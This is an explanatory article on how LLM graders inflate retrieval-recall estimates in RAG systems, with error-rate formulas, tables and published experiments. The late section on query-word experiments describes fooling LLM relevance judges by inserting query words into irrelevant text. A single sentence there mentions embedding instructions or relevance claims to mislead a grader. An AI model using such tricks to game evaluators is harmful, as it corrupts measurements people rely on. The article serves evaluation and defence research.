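# How LLM graders inflate retrieval recall, and how human-labelled samples correct the estimate

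## What retrieval recall is and how a language model grades it

Retrieval recall measures how often a search system finds the text needed to answer a question. Engineers report it for question-answering software, usually next to the share of final answers that are correct. Someone has to read the retrieved text to check whether it is the right text, and most teams don't have enough time to do this for thousands of questions. Many teams therefore give the reading to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. A model used this way is called an LLM grader, LLM judge or autorater. One mistake graders make is accepting text that does not contain the answer, which makes the reported recall too high.

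### Retrievers, passages and retrieval-augmented generation

A retriever takes a question, searches a large collection of text, and returns a small set of passages, which are short stretches cut from longer documents. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each and scored their retriever on the top 20 or 100 it returned for each question. The number of passages returned is usually written as k.

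Older retrievers rank passages by the words they share with the question, and most use a formula called BM25. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then rank passages by how close their lists are to the question's. A dense retriever can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage that describes Sauron as a villain.

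In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages for a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer. If the retriever finds nothing useful, the model has no basis for a correct answer and should decline to give one, as von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues note in *The RAT* (2026). A wrong answer can come from a failed search or from a model that misread good passages. These problems need different fixes, so teams score the retriever separately.

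*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives an example of how a passage can contain the expected answer without answering the question. The question is how many districts there are in Alabama, and the expected answer is "seven". One Wikipedia passage answers it by describing Alabama as "currently divided into seven congressional districts". Another uses the word only to say that Alabama is one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. A hypothetical third passage might describe how the state legislature redraws the congressional districts after each census, without giving their number. It would be more relevant to the question than the food-tax passage, but it wouldn't contain the answer.

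Passages that are on topic but lack the answer can also make a model's answers less accurate. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six language models one passage that contained the answer and four that did not. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the four were passages from which the model would usually attempt an answer than when they were not. A grader that accepts such passages therefore hides a fault that users will notice.

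### Two quantities called recall

The first quantity is the hit rate, the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage is sufficient:

hit rate at k = (questions with a sufficient passage among the first k) ÷ (all questions)

A passage is sufficient if it contains what is needed to give a definite answer. Google researchers have a stricter formal definition, which the next section covers. Papers use different names for retrieval recall. *PAR²-RAG* (2026) calls it "Recall@k" and *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) calls it "recall-at-K", while Karpukhin and colleagues use "top-k retrieval accuracy" and Trappolini and colleagues use "HITS".

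Document recall, the older meaning of the word, is a fraction computed for each question:

document recall = (relevant documents returned) ÷ (relevant documents in the whole collection)

Suppose a collection holds eight passages that give the number of Alabama's congressional districts, and the retriever returns two of them. Document recall is 2/8, or 25%. The same search is a full success under the hit rate, which requires only one relevant passage.

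Nobody can compute document recall for an arbitrary question in a large, changing collection, because nobody knows how many documents are relevant. *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya, 2025) explains this problem and lists several ways around it. A team can freeze part of the collection and label it. It can estimate the total, for instance by comparing what two different search methods find, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches. It can also choose a measure that doesn't need the total, such as the hit rate, which suits questions with a single short answer, where further copies of the answer add little. Lawyers and scientific reviewers do need every relevant document, and false positives affect their figures differently, as a later section explains.

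The hit rate needs a more careful definition when no single passage holds the whole answer. In HotpotQA, a widely used set of test questions, crowd workers wrote each question from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and a reader generally needs both to answer it. The formula in *PAR²-RAG*, a paper on this type of question, counts a hit as soon as one labelled passage appears, so retrieving half the evidence can earn full credit. Von Däniken and colleagues count a success only when every labelled paragraph is retrieved. For questions like these, a grader needs to judge the retrieved passages as a set.

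### Scoring a hit without a language model

Before LLM graders, a program decided whether a search was a hit, in one of two ways.

The first method is to match a gold passage. The makers of a test set record which passage contains the answer to each question, and the program checks whether the retriever returned that passage. Any other passage gets no credit, even if it also contains the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect glucose but no other sugars. The retriever found a document explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same text word for word, but the retriever didn't return it, so the program scored a miss.

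Kochergin and Konovalov measured how common this is on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations, using four retrievers of increasing strength and five documents per question. When a search returned no gold document, they had a language model check the retrieved documents against a reference answer. The share of these apparent misses that contained the answer was 28% with the weakest retriever and 72% with the strongest. Because models made these judgments, leniency could explain some of the result, but two further checks suggest that much of it is real. For the second-strongest retriever, 16% of the apparent misses included a near-verbatim copy of a gold document under another identifier, which a program can detect without a judge. In tests with three of the four retrievers, a small language model also answered 62 to 67% of the disputed questions correctly from the retrieved documents,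 compared with 1% without documents. Gold matching thus understates the hit rate. The weakest retriever returned no gold document for 71.6% of the questions, but the model judged that only 45.0% of its searches lacked the answer, if partial answers count as sufficient. For the strongest retriever, the figures were 18.4% and 4.9%. That gap is about half as wide because the strongest retriever had far fewer apparent misses, even though a larger share of them contained the answer.

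The gold passage can also be wrong. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes a question about the founding of professional ice hockey. The gold passage gives the year as 1997, while a passage labelled irrelevant gives the correct year, 1917.

The other method is to search for the answer string. If the expected answer is "seven" and any of the k passages contains "seven", the question counts as a hit. Karpukhin and colleagues scored their retriever this way on a set of questions taken from Google searches, and reported 78.4% against 59.1% for BM25, with k at 20. String search needs no gold passage, and it credits answers found in unexpected places. But it also accepts the food-tax passage, and a search for "seven" misses a passage that has only the figure 7.

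Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) measured how often a document contains the answer string without enough evidence to answer the question. They used *TriviaQA*, a collection of trivia questions paired with documents that contain the answer string. A human annotator tried to answer more than two thousand of the questions from the documents alone. The documents held enough evidence for 79.7% of the questions paired with Wikipedia articles and 75.4% of those paired with other web pages, so the evidence was insufficient in a fifth to a quarter of cases. In one example, the question is which 1961 film was inspired by a wartime campaign in the Aegean. The text describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film and names its director, but doesn't mention the campaign. TriviaQA documents average 2,895 words, so these percentages do not carry over directly to 100-word passages.

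### How the LLM grader works

An LLM grader reads the passage instead of running a string search. In principle, it can reject the food-tax passage and accept a passage that words the answer differently. It also doesn't need a list of gold passages.

Trappolini and colleagues print the full prompt they gave to the grading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It first defines a document as relevant if it directly supports at least one acceptable answer, then gives examples. For a question about where *The Great Gatsby* takes place, a passage that puts the characters in West Egg on Long Island is relevant, but a passage on Long Island's prominence in American literature is not. The prompt then tells the model to identify the specific information needed, check whether the document states or clearly implies it, and watch for common errors, such as accepting a document that has similar keywords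 but not the answer. The question, the acceptable answers and the document come last. The model returns a reason of at most two sentences and a grade, A for relevant or B for irrelevant. The warning about keywords shows that the designers expected that mistake, but not how often the model still makes it.

Other graders assess the whole set of passages at once. MLflow, an open-source toolkit for building AI applications, has a *RetrievalSufficiency judge* that takes the user's request, the retrieved documents, and either a list of expected facts or an expected response. It returns "yes" if the documents contain all the information needed and "no" if something critical is missing, along with a written explanation. Microsoft's guide to evaluating RAG applications recommends a similar check and lists it beside document recall, which an ordinary program computes from a list of known documents.

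Some prompts leave out the expected answer, which Von Däniken and colleagues describe as common practice where no gold standard exists. The grader gets the question and the retrieved text, and has to decide whether the question can be answered from the text. This saves the work of writing reference answers. But without "seven" to look for, the grader can more easily mistake a passage full of detail about Alabama's districts for an answer.

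If the grader judged all of a question's passages together, its verdict is the result for that question. If it judged each passage separately, the question is a hit when at least one passage got a yes. The reported recall is the number of hits divided by the number of questions. Trappolini and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each of five test sets, with 25 passages per question, and found at least one relevant passage for 87% of the questions. Claude supplied the verdicts for four of the sets, and the fifth came with its own labels. When the grader judges passages separately, one mistaken yes among 25 can turn a miss into a hit, so this error becomes more likely as the number of retrieved passages (k) grows.

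To test whether an open model could replace Claude, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B graded the same 1,500 passages. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. That is high, but the models could agree partly because they accept the same bad passages, so measuring the grader's error requires human labels.

### Comparing the grader with a person

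Suppose a person and a grader each judge the retrieved passages for the same 100 questions, and we treat the person's labels as correct. The counts below are invented, but they give the same error rates as the worked example in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

| | Human: sufficient | Human: insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: yes | 54 | 12 | 66 |
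| Grader: no | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 12 questions in the top row that the person marked insufficient are the false positives. Three rates follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly sufficient cases that the grader accepts: 54 of 60, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of truly insufficient cases that the grader rejects: 28 of 40, or 70%. The remaining 30% is the false-positive rate.
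- Grader precision is the share of the grader's yes verdicts that are right: 54 of 66, or about 82%.

Sensitivity and specificity are each computed within one column of the table, so they can stay the same when the retriever changes. Grader precision is computed across both columns, so it depends on how often the retriever finds sufficient passages. If a weaker retriever finds them for only 20 questions in 100, the same grader accepts 18 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. Its precision drops to 18 of 42, or 43%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. A precision figure measured on one retriever therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

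A false positive raises the hit rate by counting a miss as a hit. Wrongly rejecting a question lowers the rate, but when the retriever fails often, the grader sees many insufficient cases it could wrongly accept and few sufficient ones it could wrongly reject.

Von Däniken and colleagues found this pattern on HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the grader. Its sensitivity was 77% and its false-positive rate was 17 to 19%, depending on the retriever. It judged retrieval successful for 26 to 31% of questions, but the true figure by their standard was 15 to 22%. For the retriever with the lowest true figure, the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate imply that fewer than half of its yes verdicts were right. However, they counted retrieval as successful only if both gold paragraphs were among the five retrieved, which is gold matching again. If another paragraph supplied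 the missing fact, they counted a correct yes as a false positive, and only a person reading the paragraphs could tell how often that happened.

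## Google's sufficient-context grader and what its errors do to recall

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared graders developed at Google with human labels, and the best grader agreed with the labels 93% of the time. When the true hit rate is 60%, a grader with similar error rates could still produce an estimate of 59% if it judges the retrieved passages together, or 80% if it judges them one at a time.

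### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues use "context" to mean all the retrieved text given to the model with a question. Their informal definition of "sufficient" matches the one given earlier. It also rules out contexts that are inconclusive, contradictory or missing specialised knowledge the question requires.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by two of the Google researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A context that places the room at CERN is sufficient. Another context explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page, perhaps because of a typo in the address. It is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't name a laboratory.

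Formally, a pair consisting of a question Q and a context C is sufficient if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. This definition does not require an expected answer, so a grader can apply it to questions from real users, for which nobody has written one.

"Plausible" means only that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace, not that it is correct. FreshQA, a test set about changing facts, includes a question about how many food allergens have mandatory labelling in the United States. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame joined the list. An undated page that still gives eight would be sufficient under this definition, and a system that relied on it would answer incorrectly. Joren and colleagues accept this consequence because they want a label that works without reference answers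 and isn't affected by mistakes in them. A hit rate based on this definition therefore measures how often the retriever found a plausible answer, whether or not it was correct.

Three remarks in the paper settle harder cases:

- Multi-hop questions require the reader to combine several facts. The reader may combine facts in the context but may not invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also identifies his mother as Alice and adds that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
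- Ambiguous questions need a context that resolves the ambiguity and answers the resolved question. For "What sport does Mia play?", a context might describe one Mia from New York who plays basketball and another from California who plays volleyball. This is sufficient, because it has the answer for whichever Mia the user meant.
- Ambiguous contexts support more than one answer, and they are sufficient only if they also help the reader choose between them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, since there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

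This is a strict standard. Many readers would assume that Ali lives in France, and a grader that labelled the context sufficient on that basis would produce a false positive only because the definition rules that assumption out. Measured error rates therefore depend partly on the rules the human labellers followed.

### The test on 115 hard cases

Joren and colleagues drew 115 questions with contexts from four public test sets and deliberately made the cases difficult. Some questions need several facts, and many insufficient contexts contain closely related material, often including a name from the question. The human labellers saw the question and context but no reference answer.

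The best grader was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Following its prompt, the model lists step-by-step questions that would lead to a verdict, including questions about hidden assumptions and any arithmetic. It then answers them, writes an explanation and returns 1 or 0. One version of the prompt adds a worked example, in which the question is what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The context includes the publisher's name, the British Railways Board, and its dates, 1963 to 2001, so the verdict is 1.

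FLAMe, a smaller Google model trained for grading, can't process a long context at once, so the researchers cut each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accepted the whole context if FLAMe accepted any chunk. The other two methods need the reference answer. One uses TRUE-NLI, a model trained to check whether a text supports a given statement, and the other searches for the answer string.

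The paper gives rates, not counts, but a split of 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases reproduces the published accuracy, precision and recall of all five methods to three decimals. The counts below are derived in this way. (A later table in the paper puts the sufficient share at 54.8%, or 63 cases, so the two analyses seem to differ by one label.)

| Method | Uses reference answer | Accuracy | Sufficient cases accepted (of 62) | Insufficient cases accepted (of 53) | False-positive rate |
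|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 58 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 54 | 7 | 13.2% |
| FLAMe, any chunk | No | 87.8% | 58 | 10 | 18.9% |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6% | 45 | 3 | 5.7% |
| Answer-string search | Yes | 80.9% | 47 | 7 | 13.2% |

With the worked example, Gemini made 8 errors instead of 15. It also accepted exactly as many sufficient cases as FLAMe, but less than half as many insufficient ones. FLAMe's any-chunk rule is a likely reason, because every extra chunk is another chance to accept something wrongly. For scale, a 5% error rate on each of four chunks would produce a false-positive rate of about 19% for the whole context. But Gemini and FLAMe are different models with different prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule. TRUE-NLI also goes by its highest-scoring chunk, yet it had the fewest false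 positives, probably because it checks for one particular answer. (The researchers chose its cut-off score on these same 115 cases, which may flatter it slightly.)

The definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" are swapped in the FLAMe prompt printed in the paper's appendix, so anyone reusing it should check it first.

The estimate of Gemini's false-positive rate is imprecise because it is based on only four false positives among 53 cases. Its 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 3% to 18%. The rate could also be lower on ordinary search results, since the researchers chose hard cases.

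Checking whether a model answers correctly from the context is a poor substitute for human labels. On the same test set, five models correctly answered 71 to 86% of the questions whose context was labelled "sufficient" by humans, but also 8 to 23% of those labelled "insufficient". This can happen when a model guesses well or already knows the answer.

### Sufficiency graders in 2026

Gemini 1.5 Pro and FLAMe are old models, but tests published in 2026 with newer models don't show that the problem has gone away.

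In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) ran Google's prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using pairs of similar cases in which only one has sufficient context. In their illustration, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. In the sufficient case, one passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho and a second gives his birth year as 1969. In the other case, a passage about an award the film won in 2019 replaces the second one, so the context still has the right film, the right person and a year, but no birth year. Other pairs keep the passages and change the question, or delete a passage the answer depends on.

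Their measure is pairwise accuracy. A pair scores 1 if the grader accepts only the sufficient case, 0 if it accepts only the insufficient one, and one half if it gives both the same verdict. For yes-or-no verdicts, the average works out as:

pairwise accuracy = (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. GPT-6 Luna's pairwise accuracy averaged 0.784 over six datasets, which gives a J of about 0.57. Gemini's J on the 115 Google cases was 0.86. The same prompt can therefore perform much worse on closely matched cases, though the figures come from different tests and don't show that the newer model is worse. A J of 0.57 is consistent with any false-positive rate from zero, if the grader accepted only 57% of the sufficient cases, to 43%, if it accepted all of them.

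J varied a lot by dataset. It was about 0.73 on new questions about Wikipedia passages and 0.35 on NeoQA, a set of invented news stories that no model could have memorised. On 1,796 pairs in which the answer string appeared in both contexts, it was 0.46. A scorer that Chen and colleagues built from three small models beat GPT-6 Luna on average, with a pairwise accuracy of 0.837. Part of that lead may come from the scoring method, because numerical scores rarely tie, while GPT-6 Luna gave both cases the same verdict in 26 to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

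Chen and colleagues also tested real search results. They compared the top five passages from BM25 with the top five from a dense retriever, and kept 3,149 pairs in which only one set held every passage that the dataset's makers had marked as supporting the answer. GPT-6 Luna's J was about 0.60. This may slightly understate the model's performance, since a set that lacks a marked passage can still contain the answer in another passage, as with the gold passages discussed earlier.

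*SkillPager* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used another recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge whether excerpts from instruction documents written for AI agents contained everything the agent needed for a task. The majority of three verdicts matched a human label in 82% of 96 cases. The three verdicts had split in half of these cases, and agreement with the human label was 79% there, compared with 85% where they were unanimous.

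These agreement figures don't show whether the grader was too lenient or too strict. As their headline result, Cui and colleagues report that their method selected a sufficient excerpt for 78.9% of 1,975 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.0 to 80.6%. The interval accounts for chance in which requests were sampled, but not for the grader's mistakes. If most of those mistakes went in one direction, the true figure could lie well outside the interval.

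Kochergin and Konovalov measured a grader's errors on single passages against human judgments, which is rarely done. They used MTRAG, a set of multi-turn conversations that includes the passages its annotators saw and rejected. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 8% of the rejected passages even though it had a reference answer to compare them with. It fully accepted only 59% of the passages that the annotators had marked relevant. A relevant passage may contain only part of the reference answer, so Phi-4 was probably right not to fully accept some of the others.

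### From error rates to reported recall

Suppose the grader gives one verdict per question. Let θ be the true hit rate, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader accepts a share q₁ of the true hits and a share 1 − q₀ of the true misses, so the hit rate it reports is:

p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Gemini with the worked example accepts 93.5% of true hits (q₁ = 0.935) and 7.5% of misses (1 − q₀ = 0.075). At a true hit rate of 60%, the reported rate is 0.60 × 0.935 + 0.40 × 0.075, or about 59%. Wrongly rejected hits lower the rate by 3.9 percentage points and wrongly accepted misses raise it by 3.0, so the errors nearly cancel.

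They don't cancel at every hit rate. The grader overstates recall when the misses it accepts outnumber the hits it rejects, that is, when (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) is greater than θ(1 − q₁). Solving for θ gives the threshold:

θ < (1 − q₀) ÷ [(1 − q₀) + (1 − q₁)]

The reported hit rate is too high when the true rate is below a threshold, which is 54% for Gemini and 75% for FLAMe, and too low when the true rate is above it. The next table applies the formula to three true hit rates.

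| True hit rate | Reported by Gemini, one example | Reported by FLAMe |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 41% |
| 60% | 59% | 64% |
| 90% | 85% | 86% |

A weak retriever thus gets the most flattering figure, which matters most to a team at the start of a project.

Google's test set was too small to show whether Gemini would overstate or understate a true rate of 60%. If Gemini's sensitivity stays at 93.5% and its false-positive rate is anywhere between 3% and 18%, the reported rate could be anywhere from 57% to 63%.

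The formula can also be written as p = (1 − q₀) + J·θ. Leniency raises the reported hit rate, so even a retriever that never finds an answer gets 7.5% from Gemini. Leniency also makes the gap between two retrievers look too small. If the error rates stay the same, a real difference of 10 points shows up as only 8.6, because J is 0.86. At the J of 0.57 implied by GPT-6 Luna's results, it would show up as 5.7.

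Joren and colleagues used their grader to check existing test sets. It judged 77.4% of the contexts in FreshQA sufficient, and 44.6% of those in MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. If its error rates were the same there as on the 115 cases, solving the equation for θ gives true shares of about 81% and 43%. The correction moves the two figures by only a few points, in opposite directions.

### When one accepted passage makes a hit

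The errors add up differently when the grader judges passages one at a time and any yes makes a hit. Let α be the false-positive rate per passage and k the number of passages. In a true miss, none of the passages is sufficient, and the grader gets the question right only if it rejects all k. If its errors are independent, the probability of that is (1 − α)ᵏ. The chance that it counts the miss as a hit is therefore:

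1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 7.5% and k at 10, this is about 54%. The 7.5% comes from Gemini's verdicts on whole contexts, so applying it to single passages is an assumption. However, phi-4's rate on single passages was close, at 8%.

The rule also changes the result for true hits. Suppose exactly one of the ten passages is sufficient, and the grader accepts it with probability 93.5%. If the grader rejects it, the question still counts as a hit if the grader wrongly accepts any of the other nine. The grader therefore counts a true hit as a hit with probability 1 − 0.065 × 0.925⁹, or about 97%. With a true hit rate of 60%, the reported rate is 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.54, or about 80%. Under this rule, the grader overstates recall for any true hit rate below 94%.

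The following table keeps the true hit rate at 60% and changes only the number of passages.

| Passages (k) | Misses counted as hits, α = 7.5% | Reported hit rate, α = 7.5% | Misses counted as hits, α = 1% | Reported hit rate, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 59% | 1% | 57% |
| 5 | 32% | 70% | 5% | 58% |
| 10 | 54% | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| 20 | 79% | 91% | 18% | 64% |

In the third column, the reported rate climbs from 59% to 91% although the retriever has found nothing more. Real hit rates also rise with k, because longer lists contain more answers, so a chart of recall against k mixes real finds with accumulated grading errors. A team could conclude that retrieving 20 passages is much better than retrieving five when most of the gain comes from the grader. Even an α of 1% matters on long lists. At that error rate, Trappolini and colleagues, whose 87% hit rate came from lists of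 25 passages, would have counted about 22% of their true misses as hits.

*The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (Chen and Wang, 2026) does the same calculation in reverse, starting from a chosen overall false-alarm rate and solving for the rate per item. It studies assistants that search a store of saved memories and decide whether any is worth bringing up. For N independent items, the rate per item must be 1 − (1 − overall rate)^(1/N). If a retriever returns ten passages and the overall rate is to stay at 5%, the grader may wrongly accept only about 0.5% of insufficient passages. Confirming such a low rate at 95% confidence would take about 600 labelled insufficient passages, even if the grader made no mistakes on them.

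### Correlated errors and easy passages

In practice, errors on the same question tend not to be independent, meaning that a mistake on one passage makes a mistake on the next more likely. If the grader treats Ali's Paris as the one in France, it will probably do the same for every passage that places him in Paris. Retrievers also return near-copies of the same text, and the grader is likely to give them the same verdict.

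When the same number of false positives is concentrated on fewer questions, the grader counts fewer misses as hits. If a quarter of the questions have a false-positive rate of 30% per passage and the rest have none, the average is still 7.5%. But with ten passages per question, the grader counts 24% of misses as hits, compared with 54% when the errors are spread evenly. In the extreme case where the grader gives every passage for a question the same verdict, the figure falls to 7.5%, the same as with one passage.

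Chen and Wang measured how false alarms increase with the number of items, mainly using a similarity score rather than an LLM grader. They set a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate with 8 stored memories, then enlarged the store to 2,048. If errors were independent, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. The observed rates were 84 to 100%, so any clustering of errors did little to limit false alarms at that size. Clustering can make a bigger difference in search results, which usually contain 5 to 25 passages.

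The language models tested as judges read only the five most similar memories, whatever the size of the store. Their false alarms still rose as the store grew, though from a lower starting point, probably because a larger store contains more convincing near misses. The same should hold for document search, so an α measured on a small test collection will probably be too low for a large one.

The formula also assumes that the grader is equally likely to misjudge every passage. But passages far from the topic are easier to reject than passages that repeat the question's words, as the next section shows. Kochergin and Konovalov tested easy cases by giving graders five passages retrieved for a different conversation in the same subject area. Over 858 questions, Qwen3-14B accepted none of these contexts, phi-4 accepted 4.1%, and four smaller models accepted between 6.8% and 30.7%.

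α is usually lower for passages further down the list, so a better estimate multiplies together each passage's own chance of being rejected. If α is 7.5% for the first three passages and 1% for the other seven, the chance of rejecting all ten is 0.925³ × 0.99⁷, or about 74%. The grader then counts about 26% of misses as hits. That is about half the figure for a constant 7.5%, but more than three times the rate for a single verdict on the whole set.

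Judging the whole set of passages at once keeps false positives from accumulating, and multi-hop questions require it. The model must be able to read all the passages together, which FLAMe could not. Teams that keep the any-passage rule can measure its effect by having people label a sample of whole questions as hits or misses. The false-positive rate from that sample already includes the effects of clustering and of the mix of easy and hard passages, so it can be used directly in the formula for p.

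## Query-word experiments: why graders accept passages that do not answer

Much of the evidence on why graders accept bad passages comes from researchers who build tests for search engines. They have thousands of passages that trained assessors have already labelled, so they can compare a model's judgments with human ones, then alter a passage and see whether the model's judgment changes. Their labels record relevance, meaning how well a passage serves a search query, which is close to sufficiency but not identical to it.

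### Nine models on TREC passages

Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They took 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks, collected the top ten passages from seven search systems, and kept the 4,222 passages that TREC assessors had labelled. The labels run from 0 to 3:

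- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, which may be unclear or hidden among other material.
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

By TREC convention, 2 and 3 count as relevant. The assessors marked 33% of the passages relevant.

Nine older models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI graded the same passages with three prompts. The basic prompt gives the scale and asks for a number. The rationale prompt asks for an explanation first. The utility prompt asks how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report.

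The five stronger models marked between 31% and 84% of the passages relevant, depending on the model and prompt. Their "not relevant" verdicts were right 82 to 98% of the time, but their "relevant" verdicts were right only 39 to 69% of the time. The table shows six of the 15 combinations of model and prompt. The last two columns are calculated from rounded published figures, so they could be off by a percentage point or two.

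| Model and prompt | Marked relevant | "Relevant" verdicts right | "Not relevant" verdicts right | False-positive rate | Relevant passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+, basic | 84% | 39% | 98% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaMA3 70B, basic | 63% | 49% | 94% | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-4, basic | 53% | 56% | 92% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude-3 Opus, rationale | 50% | 58% | 91% | 31% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 32% | 69% | 84% | 15% | 33% |
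| GPT-4, rationale | 31% | 68% | 82% | 15% | 37% |

Low precision doesn't prove that a grader is lenient, because precision also depends on the mix of passages. Two-thirds of these passages were not relevant, so a grader that tossed a coin would be right in only 33% of its "relevant" verdicts. GPT-4 with the rationale prompt was wrong in about a third of its "relevant" verdicts, yet it marked slightly fewer passages relevant than the assessors did. The share of passages marked relevant is a better sign of leniency, and it was above the assessors' 33% in 13 of the 15 combinations.

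Under the any-passage rule, a grader with even the lowest false-positive rate here, 15%, would count about 80% of misses as hits when given ten passages, if its errors were independent. Some of these false positives may be the assessor's mistakes, which a later section covers.

### Why Cohen's kappa can hide leniency

Researchers often judge a grader by Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance:

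κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the human would agree if each kept their own share of "relevant" verdicts but handed them out at random. On these passages, GPT-4 and Claude-3 Opus both had a kappa of 0.49 with the rationale prompt. Their errors were very different:

| Per 100 passages | GPT-4 | Claude-3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
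| Grader and human both say relevant | 21 | 29 |
| Only the grader says relevant | 10 | 21 |
| Only the human says relevant | 12 | 4 |
| Both say not relevant | 57 | 46 |
| Total the grader marks relevant | 31 | 50 |

GPT-4's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel, so its total is close to the human total of 33. Most of Claude's errors are false positives, so its total is 50% higher than the human one. Kappa depends on the number of disagreements and on how often the model and the assessors each choose "relevant", but it does not show whether the disagreements are mostly false positives or false negatives. Claude agreed with the assessors slightly less often than GPT-4 did, but its chance agreement was also lower (50% against 56%), and the two differences offset each other in the kappa calculation.

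A kappa in the human range is therefore weak evidence about whether recall is inflated. Alaofi and colleagues compared their models' kappas with those from earlier studies in which pairs of people labelled the same documents, and most of the stronger models fell within the human range. The human figures came from older collections with different documents. People often disagree about relevance, so this range is not a demanding standard. Two people who disagree equally often in both directions will report about the same share of passages as relevant, but a grader with the same kappa can report a much higher share. Reporting each side's share of "yes" verdicts alongside kappa, or all four counts in the agreement table, would show the difference.

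### Adding the query's words to irrelevant text

Alaofi and colleagues read through the disagreements and noticed that wrongly accepted passages often repeated the query without giving the searcher anything useful. For the query "business architect role definition", GPT-4 accepted a passage that is a string of questions and headings. The passage includes the question of what a business architect does, repeats the phrase "Business Architect Role Definition", and moves on to career paths and certifications, but it never defines the role.

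With the basic prompt, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. The difference was in the same direction for all nine models. But passages that share words with a query usually share its topic too, so this comparison can't show that the shared words caused the errors.

To find the cause, the researchers added query words to text that was certain to be irrelevant. Some of it was 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, and the rest was real passages that both the assessors and the model had scored 0. The researchers inserted either the whole query at a random point or its words scattered separately. The correct score is still 0, so the test needs no new human labels.

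With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score of 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. If any score above 0 counts as an error, the error rate was 30% with the basic prompt, 17% with the rationale prompt and 11% with the utility prompt.

GPT-4 gave 20 to 46% of the real passages a score above 0, depending on the prompt and the type of insertion. Most of these scores were 1, which TREC counts as not relevant, so the inserted words often raised a passage's score but much less often made it count as relevant. If a team asks the grader for a plain yes or no, the error rate on such passages is probably closer to the share scored above 1 than to the share scored above 0.

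Other models differed widely. Averaged over the three prompts, real passages with the whole query inserted got a mean score of 0.16 from GPT-4o, 0.38 from GPT-4 and 1.39 from Command-R. The nonsense passages had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and the mean error on these tests was −0.68, so models that agreed more with people tended to do better, but kappa accounts for less than half of the variation. Text inside a passage can also mislead a grader if it contains instructions to the grader or a claim that the passage is relevant.

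Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*. For all nine models, they found a statistically significant difference in query words between wrongly accepted and rightly rejected passages. They also used the models' labels to score the 163 search systems in the two TREC tracks.

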